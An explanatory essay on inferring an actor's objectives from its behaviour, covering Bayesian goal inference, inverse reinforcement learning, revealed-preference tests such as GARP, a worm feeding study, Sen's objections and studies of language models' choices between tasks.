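# Inferring an actor's real objectives from its behaviour when its aims are unlike the observer's

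## What is being inferred, and from what evidence

Inferring an actor's objective means working back from what it does to what it is trying to bring about. The actor may be a person, a state, an armed group, an animal or an AI system. The observer may be an intelligence analyst, an economist studying household purchases, a biologist watching an animal forage, or a program meant to help its user. Observers have evidence of the actor's actions, and often its words, but they can't observe its aim directly, and one action is usually consistent with several aims.

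A hypothetical government expels foreign inspectors from its military sites. An analyst abroad can think of four reasons. The government may be building a weapon at one of the sites. It may have no weapon and an army weaker than it looks, and want to keep its neighbours from finding out. It may want voters and officers at home to see it stand up to foreigners. Or one of the sites may be on ground that the country's religion bars unbelievers from entering, and the government may feel a duty to remove them. Any of these motives would lead to the expulsion, but other states would want to respond to each one differently.

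### Four sources of one act

An actor's behaviour depends on its beliefs, constraints and way of reasoning as well as its objective. *Explaining Social Change* (Hedström, 2006) treats desires, beliefs and opportunities as the immediate causes of action, and gives the example of a Mr Smith who leaves home without an umbrella. Smith may expect a dry day because he read yesterday's forecast by mistake. His son may have taken the only umbrella in the house. Or Smith may expect rain and have an umbrella to hand, but like walking in a downpour. The missing umbrella reveals an unusual desire only in the third case.

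The same reasoning applies to the expulsion. Suppose an analyst assumes that the government believes the inspectors are honest, is free to let them stay, and weighs consequences calmly. On those assumptions, a government with nothing to hide would lose little by keeping the inspectors, so expelling them suggests a weapons programme.

The inference also depends on what the government believes. If it thinks the inspectors' reports will guide an enemy air raid, it may expel them simply to avoid being bombed, whether or not it is building anything. Iran's current dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, is roughly similar. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country faced military threats, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated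 Press, 2026). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026); Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed nuclear sites since American and Israeli strikes in June 2025. A government that feared another raid and a government with work to hide would both keep inspectors out, so the refusal alone does not reveal Iran's objective.

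Constraints matter just as much. *Constraints* (Elster, 2015) explains the phrase "He did the best he could" by saying that desires define what is best, while opportunities and abilities define what he could do. If the generals control the sites and the cabinet cannot overrule them, the expulsion is evidence about the generals and perhaps not about the cabinet. An actor may also have only bad options. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes Iraq's leaders as being in that position between 1991 and 2003, because both further disclosures about their weapons and continued denial made an end to sanctions unlikely. They also had trouble getting their own subordinates to do what they wanted. An observer who believed that Iraq had a clear way to end sanctions would have taken its failure to use it as a sign of some powerful motive, when there may have been no such way.

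The remaining thing to infer is how the actor reasons, which *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models alongside beliefs. Its simulated agent, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Alice discounts hyperbolically, which means she gives disproportionate weight to immediate rewards. Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When an agent chose doughnuts on two outings out of three, the model still gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. Under a model without this inconsistency, the choices indicated a preference for doughnuts. A cabinet can also act against its own plans. It may have intended to keep weapons inspectors until sanctions ended, but expelled them on the eve of a national holiday as a crowd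 cheered, and regretted it within the month. An analyst who infers a settled preference for defiance from that lapse would be wrong about the cabinet's aims.

### The terms

An actor's *objective* is what it tries to bring about for its own sake. Its *strategy* is how it pursues that objective, given its constraints and what it expects others to do. In the invented case, the weapon is probably part of the strategy. The objective might be the regime's survival, which bluffing about the strength of a weak army would also serve.

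The same objective can lead to opposite acts, depending on what the actor expects others to do. W. W. Norton's *Interactions*, a textbook chapter on international politics, describes a Chinese ship ordering Vietnamese fishermen to leave a fishing ground. The fishermen's best response is to stay if they expect the ship to back down and to leave if they expect it to ram them, though they want the fishing ground just as much in either case.

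A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the actor prefers. When the actor makes a series of choices over time, a *reward function* is more convenient. It scores each action in each situation, and the observer assumes that the actor tries to maximise the total score. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, that an actor takes in each situation. Inferring an objective presumes that the actor has a stable one, which formal tests of consistency can check.

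To infer the reward from the policy, the observer also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how objectives turn into behaviour. The simplest model assumes that the actor always chooses the best action. More often, researchers assume that it usually does so but sometimes makes mistakes, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a form of noisy optimality. Inverse reinforcement learning is the field concerned with computing which reward functions would explain an observed policy.

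### A model with three states

Computer scientists usually model the actor's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

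The inspectors example can be modelled with three states: *in*, *out* and *struck*. Each step is a year. While the inspectors are in, the government can keep them or expel them, and if it expels them, the next year begins with them out. Expulsion is final. In each year with the inspectors out, foreign powers bomb the sites with probability *p*, which moves the country permanently to *struck*. A year scores 4 with the inspectors in, 6 with them out and 0 after a strike, and the discount factor is 0.9.

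Keeping the inspectors for good is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 and so on, which comes to 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. For expulsion, write *V* for the worth of a future that begins with the inspectors out. The government collects 6, and with probability 1 − *p* finds itself in the same position a year later, so

V = 6 + 0.9 (1 − p) V, which gives V = 6 / (1 − 0.9 (1 − p)).

If the chance of a strike is one in fifty, *V* is 50.85 and expelling the inspectors now is worth 4 + 0.9 × 50.85, or about 49.8, so the government expels them. If the chance is one in ten, *V* falls to 31.58 and expelling them is worth only 32.4, so the government lets them stay.

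The observer has to reason in the opposite direction, from the expulsion of the inspectors to how much the government must value a year without them. If an unknown *r* replaces the 6, expulsion is worth more than 40 whenever *r* is greater than 40 × (1 − 0.9 (1 − *p*)). If the government puts the risk at one in fifty, *r* only has to exceed 4.72, barely more than the 4 it gets with inspectors present. If it puts the risk at one in ten, *r* must exceed 7.6. The threshold also depends on how impatient the government is. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a one-in-ten risk, it is 4.4.

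This model represents all four sources of behaviour: the government's objective by the reward function, its beliefs by its own estimate of *p*, its constraints by the list of available actions, and its way of reasoning by the behavioural model. The discount factor is harder to classify, since impatience could count as part of what an actor wants or as part of how it decides.

### Weighing objectives with Bayes' rule

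The three-state sum assumed a government that never errs, and it yielded a cut-off. Real observers have to deal in degrees, and the general form of the inference is Bayes' rule:

P(objective | act) = P(act | objective) × P(objective) / P(act).

P(objective) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to an objective before the act. P(act | objective) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an actor with that objective would do this, and it comes from the behavioural model. P(act) is the sum of prior times likelihood over every objective on the list. P(objective | act) is the *posterior*, the probability of the objective given the act. The following example uses invented figures to show one update by an analyst who initially leans towards a weapons programme.

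| Objective | Prior | Likelihood of expulsion | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a weapon | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Hide weakness | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 15% |
| Show defiance at home | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 15% |
| Obey a religious duty | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 20% |

The products add up to 0.40, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The probability of the weapons hypothesis rises from 40% to 50%, a small change for so dramatic an act. The probability of religious duty doubles, because a government under that duty would very probably expel the inspectors.

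The inference depends heavily on the prior. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, a 2023 paper about animated characters whose goals a viewer infers from their movements, uses a uniform prior to reflect ignorance and a likelihood that favours higher-value actions without ruling out the others. If the prior over the four objectives here is uniform and the likelihoods are unchanged, religious duty is the most probable objective at 44%, and the weapon is at 28%.

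The result is worse if the analyst never lists religious duty as a possible objective. The remaining priors are then scaled up to sum to one, and the weapon's posterior becomes 0.20 / 0.32, or 62.5%. Later evidence cannot correct the omission, because an objective with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero. Observers are most likely to omit motives they do not share, through projection, the habit of ascribing one's own motives to others.

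The list can include more than objectives. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) applies the rule to beliefs and desires together. In one of its animations, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that the student most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. The paper's model gave a similar answer. Reaching this answer requires considering a truck that is not in the scene.

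### What makes an aim look alien

An actor can seem alien for several largely unrelated reasons. The government may have a goal that the analyst does not share, such as keeping unbelievers off sacred ground. It may want security, trade and respect, as the analyst's own government does, but give far more weight to respect. It may have the same goals and priorities but believe that the inspectors are spies. Or it may make decisions by consulting scripture or precedent instead of weighing consequences.

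Only ends and weights are part of the objective, but a difference in belief can easily be mistaken for a difference in weights. In the three-state model, an analyst who puts the chance of a strike at one in ten, and assumes the government does too, will infer that the government gives a year without inspectors a score above 7.6, and may call that fanatical. If the government in fact puts the chance at one in fifty, a score of 5 is enough to explain its behaviour.

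The religious reading is harder to classify, because a faith can give the government either a goal that it weighs against others or a rule that it obeys whatever the consequences. A single expulsion is consistent with both. But if the government was obeying a rule, the sanctions it accepted don't measure how much it wanted the inspectors gone.

### Three uses for the answer

How accurate the inference must be depends on its purpose. An observer who only wants to predict the actor can often do so even after inferring the wrong objective. Skalse and Abate note that in imitation learning, where a machine learns to copy a demonstrator, the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as they help the machine copy.

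An observer who knows what a system is maximising may still be unable to predict its choices when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned the exact effects of each. They construct two internal models that the system might have, both consistent with every observation. Then a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure. The treatments now score 0.2 and 0.8 on average under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

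Bargaining requires more than a forecast. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare define it as an interaction in which actors must choose outcomes that make one better off at another's expense, so each side needs to know what the other would give up and how much it would want in return. Suppose two governments both put the risk of a strike at one in fifty, but one scores a year without inspectors at 6 and the other at 8. Both expel their inspectors, so a forecaster doesn't need to tell them apart, but a negotiator does, because it would take benefits worth about 1.1 points a year to persuade the first government to keep its inspectors and about 2.8 to persuade the second. No amount of such benefits would persuade a government that obeys a rule whatever the consequences, though an offer to leave the sacred site off the inspection list might.

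Serving the actor's interests is the most demanding purpose, because a helper acts on the inferred objective and the actor bears the consequences of a mistake. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict the smoking very well without capturing what the smoker values, and a helper relying on it would supply more cigarettes. Helpers also have to recognise goals that the actor tries and fails to reach. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that infers goals from action sequences that include failed attempts and backtracking. It models an actor that plans a little way ahead and then replans. In the paper's experiments, it inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian versions of inverse reinforcement learning.

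Some actors are still learning how to get what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a roughly optimal actor, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies learners whose choices start out poor and improve. For some methods and settings, it proves guarantees on what an observer can recover, and for others it proves that no guarantee is possible. A cabinet in its first month of office is a learner of this kind. If it expelled the inspectors in a clumsy attempt to win concessions, a friendly state that took the act at face value would help it keep them out.

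## Testing whether the behaviour fits any stable objective

Before working out which objective an actor has, an observer can check whether its choices fit any single objective. Suppose a government buys mostly missiles one year and mostly hospital equipment the next. Its aims may have changed, or it may have the same aims and be responding to new prices. Economists have a test that can sometimes rule out the second explanation. It requires a record of what the actor chose and what else it could have afforded at the time.

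### From Samuelson to Varian

The test grew out of a proposal that Paul Samuelson made in 1938. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first bundle. Under Samuelson's *weak axiom*, the shopper should not reveal the opposite preference on another day. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces how the test developed from there. In 1950 Houthakker extended the ban to longer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Both assumed that the observer knew the shopper's whole demand function, meaning what the shopper would buy at any prices and income. Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and worked from a finite list of purchases. In 1982 Varian named Afriat's condition the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) and supplied a fast way to check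 it by computer.

To state the axiom, number the purchases. In purchase *t* the actor faces prices pₜ and buys the bundle xₜ, and pₜ·x is what a bundle x would cost at those prices. Two relations between bundles follow:

- xₜ R xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, so the actor bought xₜ when xₛ cost no more.
- xₜ P xₛ if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ, so the actor bought xₜ when xₛ cost strictly less.

The data satisfy GARP if they contain no chain of purchases in which

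x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ and xₖ P x₁.

The last relation must be strict because an actor may be indifferent between two bundles of equal cost and pick either. But if the rejected bundle was cheaper, the actor could have bought it and spent the difference on more of something, so an actor that always has a use for a little more must strictly prefer what it bought.

### Two purchases that contradict each other

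An actor buys two goods on two occasions. At prices (1,2), where the first good costs 1 and the second costs 2, it buys the bundle (2,4). At prices (2,1) it buys (4,2).

| Prices | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 10 | 8 |
| (2,1) | 8 | 10 |

Both times, the actor bought more of the more expensive good, spending 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8. The first purchase implies a strict preference for (2,4) over (4,2), and the second implies the reverse, so the data violate GARP.

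If the actor had bought (4,2) at prices (1,2) and (2,4) at prices (2,1), it would have spent 8 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 10. Neither purchase would then show how the actor ranks the two bundles, so the contradiction would disappear.

A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish slight inconsistencies from large ones, so Afriat also devised an efficiency index. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define it using a number *e* between 0 and 1. The observer counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than *e* times what the actor spent, and the index is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the actor spent 10 and the rejected bundle cost 8 on both occasions. When *e* is above 0.8, the threshold of 10*e* is above 8, so both strict preferences remain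 and contradict each other. When *e* is exactly 0.8, the threshold equals the rejected bundle's cost, and both preferences weaken to "at least as good". An indifferent actor could then have made both purchases, so the index is 0.8.

The index measures wasted money. An actor with a stable objective and an index of 0.8 could have done equally well with 80% of what it spent. A trader could collect the waste by buying each bundle at the prices where it costs 8 and selling it to the actor at the prices where it costs 10, for a profit of 4 on sales of 20. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index misses a contradiction in one special case. If the second purchase had been (6,2), it would have cost exactly 10 at the first prices, the same as (2,4). GARP still fails, because (2,4) was much cheaper than (6,2) at the second prices. But setting *e* even slightly below 1 removes the first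 comparison and breaks the cycle, so the index is 1.

A failure has several possible explanations. The actor's objective may have changed between purchases, or the actor may have made a mistake. The observer's records may also be wrong. To check this, Varian computed the smallest errors in the recorded quantities that would make the data pass, then judged whether errors of that size were plausible. Or the "actor" may be two people. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that households often fail when economists treat them as single agents, and that economists now often model household members as having separate preferences and bargaining over what to buy. Similarly, a foreign ministry and a general staff that take turns deciding could produce contradictory behaviour even if each had a steady objective, and an observer would be wrong to conclude from this that the state was irrational.

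### What a pass establishes

Afriat's theorem connects the axiom to objectives. For any finite list of purchases, the following conditions are equivalent:

1. Some preference ranking explains every purchase, and for every bundle there is another close by that the actor would like better.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that for all *s* and *t*

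   uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase.

In the third condition, uₜ is the score of the bundle bought in purchase *t*, and λₜ is how much an extra unit of money was worth to the actor at that moment. Bundle xₛ can outscore xₜ by at most λₜ times the extra money it would have cost at the prices of purchase *t*.

In the contradictory example, each rejected bundle cost 2 less than the chosen one, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. These can't both hold, because each bundle would have to score lower than the other. With the bundles swapped, each rejected bundle cost 2 more, and the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂. If both λs are 1, any two scores that differ by no more than 2 satisfy both inequalities, so the actor may prefer (4,2), prefer (2,4), or like them equally.

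So a pass leaves a whole set of utility functions. Write *a* and *b* for the quantities of the two goods. Afriat's method of building a function from the numbers, with both scores at 0, gives

U(a,b) = the smaller of (a + 2b − 8) and (2a + b − 8).

The product *a* × *b* also fits the swapped purchases perfectly, since an actor maximising it spends half its money on each good. But the two functions predict different purchases if the prices change to (1,10) and the actor has 12 to spend. An actor maximising the first function would buy 12 of the first good and none of the second. An actor maximising the product would still spend half its money on each good and buy (6, 0.6).

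If any ranking of the first kind explains the purchases, an increasing and concave function does too, so the fourth condition adds nothing to the first. Concavity implies that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. An observer who finds that an actor passes therefore learns nothing about whether it actually likes mixtures or wants more of every good.

### How easily a random actor would pass

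Some records have little or no chance of failing the test. A single purchase always satisfies GARP, so one expulsion of inspectors cannot show whether a government is consistent. Any number of purchases will also satisfy GARP if prices stay the same and the actor only grows richer. The actor can still afford its earlier bundles but could not have afforded the later ones before, so its choices cannot form a cycle. The observer needs budgets that cross, so that each allows some bundles the other does not.

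In 1987, Bronars proposed measuring this by calculating how often an actor that spends its whole budget at random would violate the axiom. Demuynck and Hjertstrand call the result the *power* of the test. If the actor has 10 to spend on each of the two budgets above, and every division of the money is equally likely, the power is 1/9. A contradiction requires the actor to spend less than a third of its money on the first good at prices (1,2) and less than a third on the second good at prices (2,1), which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3. A random actor would therefore pass eight times out of nine, so a pass on these two budgets is almost no evidence of a stable objective, though a failure would still be informative.

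A related measure, *predictive success*, is the observed pass rate minus the random pass rate. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that the actors passed about as often as random choosers would.

### Worms on a budget

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, applied the test to an animal with 302 neurons. They held each worm by its middle with a vacuum clamp, at the border between two streams of liquid carrying different bacteria. Worms grow quickly on the bacteria in one stream and somewhat less quickly on those in the other. The worm swung its head between the streams and swallowed by pumping its throat, and the researchers counted the pumps with electrodes. Pumps served as money, because a pump used on one food could not be used on the other. Diluting a food raised its price, because the worm then got fewer bacteria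 per pump.

The experiment used 203 worms and seven budgets. About half the worms had first spent roughly a day on a plate with patches of both foods. Both groups' average choices satisfied GARP across all seven budgets. The researchers then simulated 100 million data sets to check whether sampling error could have hidden a violation, and found none.

But a worm feeding at random would have passed on those seven budgets 87% of the time, so two passes out of two give a predictive success of only 0.13. Katzen and colleagues recognised this weakness, so they fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict choices on 11 budgets from earlier experiments, which random choosers pass only 6% of the time. The predicted choices passed with a probability of at least 0.98.

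This helps less than it might seem to, because no worm fed on the 11 budgets. The curve also showed worms spending a steadily larger share of their pumps on the better food as it became relatively cheaper. Katzen and colleagues prove that any chooser that follows such a rising curve satisfies GARP, so once they had fitted one, the pass was nearly certain. The proof also shows that a simple mechanism can produce consistent choices. A worm could satisfy GARP by bending its head further towards whichever side smelled better, even if nothing in its nervous system represented utility.

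Each worm faced only one budget, to keep it from getting full, so no individual worm had a chance to contradict itself. The consistency is therefore a property of the worms' average choices.

Even a strong pass would not have shown what the worms were after. Katzen and colleagues considered three natural candidates: the amount of the better food, the total amount of food, and potential for growth, which they estimated by multiplying each food's density by the growth rate it supports. A worm maximising any of these should generally have fed from only one stream, but the real worms ate some of both. They may benefit from a mixture, or may sample the second stream in case something better turns up there. They may also be unable to stop waving their heads, in which case the mixed diet reflects a constraint rather than a preference. No simple version of the obvious guess, that a feeding worm wants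 food, fits the data, though the guess is surely right in some sense.

### Why every behaviour maximises something

Purchases can fail GARP only because economists restrict what the objective may be. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a constant utility function, which gives every bundle the same score, fits any purchases, since an actor that doesn't care what it gets may choose anything. Economists exclude this function by assuming that some nearby bundle is always better.

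A second restriction, which is easier to overlook, is that the score must depend only on the bundle. Without it, the contradictory shopper becomes consistent. Its objective could be to own (2,4) when prices are (1,2) and (4,2) when prices are (2,1). If each of those outcomes scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the shopper achieved the highest possible score both times.

An observer can construct an objective to fit any behaviour by listing every situation the actor was in and what it did there, then assigning a score of 1 to doing exactly that in that situation and 0 to doing anything else. Every actor maximises its total score under an objective built this way, even a stone that lay still all year. A reward of zero for every action similarly fits any policy in a sequential problem. If the objective may refer to anything at all, "the actor is maximising something" is true of every actor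 and gives no information about any of them. An objective built from a list of past behaviour also doesn't predict what the actor will do in a situation that is not on the list.

The observer can make the claim informative by restricting the objective further. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states of the world. A consumer can buy income that arrives only in the first state, at a price of 2 per unit, or only in the second, at a price of 1. The consumer buys one unit of the first kind. A single purchase cannot violate GARP, so some increasing utility function explains it. But the same money would have bought two units of the second kind, with the same chance of being paid. If the objective may depend only on amounts of money and their probabilities, and more money is better, no objective explains even this single purchase. This stricter test also assumes that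 the consumer accepts the stated odds.

An observer may not know which restrictions to place on an unfamiliar actor's objective. Some people, for example, will not buy or sell anything on the Sabbath. An observer who had never heard of the Sabbath could reasonably assume that shoppers care about the goods and not the day of the week, and so mistake these people's steady objective for an erratic one.

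### Menus, manners and Sen's objection

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen called the idea of testing consistency from choices alone "essentially confused". He argued that an observer can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a fruit basket but takes one when two are left. The guest chooses nothing over the apple in the first case and the apple over nothing in the second, although the only difference is an extra apple that the guest did not take. Another of Sen's guests likes cake but won't take the largest slice. Offered two slices, this guest takes the smaller. When the host adds a third slice, bigger than both, the guest takes the larger of the original two. Both guests break a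 standard axiom, by which an option chosen from a larger menu should still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it, but nobody at the table would think either guest was confused.

A menu can also carry information. In an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 work, a customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. The customer's tastes stay the same, but the longer menu changes what the customer believes about the cook, presumably because a kitchen that serves frog's legs is more likely to cook steak well.

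One reply is that the observer has described the options badly, because taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts. If the observer separates them, the guest has a simple ranking: an apple that leaves one for somebody else, then nothing, then the last apple. This is a good answer to the example, but an observer who may redescribe the options after every surprise can make any behaviour consistent. The observer should therefore keep a redescription only if it predicts new choices. For example, a guest who is avoiding rudeness should also leave the last pear, but should eat the last apple when dining alone.

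Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, separate norms from preferences. The observer first specifies which options the norm forbids on each menu, then checks whether the actor chose the best of those that remain. Politeness forbids the guest from taking the last apple, so taking nothing is compatible with liking apples. The method works well when the observer knows the norm independently of the choices. If the observer has to infer the norm from the choices, any choice can be explained by guessing that the norm forbade everything else.

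In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) held that a suitable account of maximising can allow for preferences about how a choice comes about and who makes it, but that the regularities assumed in standard models would then need significant changes. His objection therefore leaves the mathematics of GARP intact but affects how an observer should interpret a failure to satisfy it. A state that turns down the largest share in every settlement may be erratic, or it may think that taking the largest share is shameful. The observer can find support for the second explanation in the state's choices only after thinking of it, and the idea will most likely come from other evidence, such as what the state's officials praise and condemn.

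### Language models that had to do what they chose

Several research groups have looked for stable preferences in language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. However, these were only stated preferences, and the answers had no consequences for the models.

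*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests on 20 models from ten providers. A model saw two tasks, named the one it preferred, and then had to start doing it. One experiment gave each model 900 pairs drawn from 200 questions in ten categories, from troubleshooting to ethical judgement. Another used 720 pairs drawn from 180 professional tasks in nine sectors of the economy.

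The researchers could not apply GARP, the test that *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) uses, because these tasks have no prices. Instead, they counted cycles, which are sets of three tasks where a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Three random choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce cycles a quarter of the time. On the questions, more capable models produced cycles less often, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models. This agrees with the result in *Utility Engineering*.

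Position bias complicates the finding. Many models favoured either the first option or the second, regardless of content. The most extreme was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1 on the professional tasks. Because the researchers randomised the order, a model that always picks the first option in effect chooses between tasks at random, and produces cycles at the random rate. Models that reasoned before answering had much weaker position biases on average, so part of the apparent growth in coherence could be a decline in position bias.

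As a check, Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong biases. On the questions, the correlation among the remaining 14 models was −0.60, which is still unlikely to be chance, although a second measure based on ranks weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 was −0.25, which could easily be chance. The evidence that preferences become more coherent with capability is therefore fairly good for questions and weak for professional work.

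The researchers regard the unfiltered figures as more representative because they consider a model with cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. But the cause matters to an observer who wants to infer an objective. A model that always takes the first option is following a stable rule unrelated to the tasks, and would count as consistent if its objective could refer to position. The observer can detect this rule by offering every pair in both orders. If the model's choices cycle among the tasks in either order, it has no ranking of them to find.

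Rankings of single tasks also leave out quantity. Katzen and colleagues note that in earlier animal studies, choices between pairs of items could be free of cycles without showing that the animal maximises utility, because they didn't test whether it prefers more to less. Wang and colleagues varied quantity in a third experiment, where each model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. For outputs of the same length, models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models, most clearly among the nine that always reason before answering, where the correlation was 0.83. An observer therefore can't assume that a system trained to be helpful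 will treat all work alike.

The objective behind these choices is harder to name. Nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure" questions, which the researchers made by letting models write whatever they liked and then composing questions that would call for similar answers. The models may enjoy a kind of leisure, as the label suggests, or they may just tend towards the text they produce most readily; either would lead to the same choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some other feature of the tasks, correlated with the labels, could be driving the preferences.

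Two other studies from 2026, which Wang and colleagues cite, give further reason for caution. Yamin and colleagues found only moderate internal coherence in models' revealed preferences. Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. A ranking can predict which of two tasks a model will pick even if the model won't work harder to get the one it ranks higher.

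## Separating what the actor wants from what it believes

A consistency test such as GARP assumes that the shopper knows what is in each bundle. A government that fears an attack, or a doctor looking at an unclear scan, has to choose without knowing the true situation. The choice then depends on both how likely the actor thinks each outcome is and how much the actor minds it.

### The threshold for acting

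Suppose a government must decide whether to mobilise against a neighbour that may be about to attack. It can make two mistakes. A false alarm, which means mobilising against a neighbour with no such plans, costs it *F*. A miss, which means doing nothing before a real attack, costs it *M*. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the government puts the probability of an attack at *p*, mobilising has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and waiting has an expected cost of pM. Mobilising is at least as good when pM ≥ (1 − p)F, and dividing both sides by (1 − p)M gives

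p / (1 − p) ≥ F / M.

The left side is the government's estimate of the odds of an attack, and the right side depends on its objective. An analyst who sees the government mobilise can infer that the left side is at least as large as the right, but not the value of either.

A government that is only just willing to mobilise sees the same expected harm in a missed attack as in a false alarm. It may think an attack 50% likely and mind both errors equally, or it may think an attack 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9) and mind a missed attack nine times as much as a false alarm. An analyst who knows that no attack was coming would find the first government paranoid and the second careful.

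Watching more decisions will not separate a government's prior belief about an attack from its preferences if both stay the same from case to case. Suppose the analyst works out exactly how much evidence the government needs: it mobilises on reports of troop movements that are nine times as likely before an attack as in ordinary times. By Bayes' rule, such reports multiply the government's prior odds by 9, so at the threshold the prior odds times 9 equal F/M, where F and M are how much it minds a false alarm and a miss. This fits a government that has a prior of 10% and minds both errors equally, but it also fits one that has a prior of 1% and minds a miss 11 times as much as a false alarm.

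A change in belief that the analyst controls would separate what the actor wants from what it believes. If a source that both of the original governments trusted completely told them the chance of an attack was 20%, each would put the odds at 1/4. The government that minds both errors equally would stand down, and the one that minds a miss nine times as much as a false alarm would stay mobilised.

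### Bets, and what the prize is worth

The classical way to infer an actor's beliefs is to offer it bets. If the government would rather have a bet that pays $100 million if an attack comes than one that pays the same if no attack comes, it presumably thinks an attack is more likely than not. Ramsey and de Finetti both had this idea, and in 1954 Leonard Savage built a general theory on it.

Savage's theory has three ingredients: *states* of the world, such as attack and no attack; *consequences*, which are what the actor ends up with; and *acts*, which assign a consequence to every state. The actor ranks the acts, and Savage's axioms restrict the ranking. One axiom requires the actor to rank consequences the same way whichever state obtains. Another requires that its choice of which event to bet on should not depend on the size of the prize. Savage proved that an actor who satisfies all the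 axioms ranks acts by their expected utility:

value of act f = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(f(s)).

In outline, the proof derives the probabilities first. One event counts as more probable than another if the actor would rather win a prize when the first happens than when the second does. Dividing the world into ever finer, equally likely pieces turns that ordering into numbers. The utilities then come from how the actor trades consequences between events whose probabilities are now fixed. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, describe the resulting probabilities as uniquely determined, which seems to be what an observer needs.

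The probabilities inferred from an actor's choices are unique only if the utility function *u* is the same in every state, so that a sum of money is worth as much in war as in peace. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that without this assumption, other probabilities fit the same choices equally well. If we replace the probabilities p(s) with any others, q(s), that give every state some chance, and multiply the utility of everything in state *s* by p(s)/q(s), each term of the expected utility sum is unchanged, so every act keeps its value.

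Suppose the government is indifferent between the two $100 million bets. This could mean that it thinks an attack 50% likely, which is Savage's reading, or that it thinks an attack only one-third likely but values money twice as much in wartime, since 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. The second reading is more natural for a government that would need to buy ammunition. Savage's axioms can't exclude it, because they only concern the order of the prizes, and doubling the worth of every prize in wartime leaves that order the same as in peacetime.

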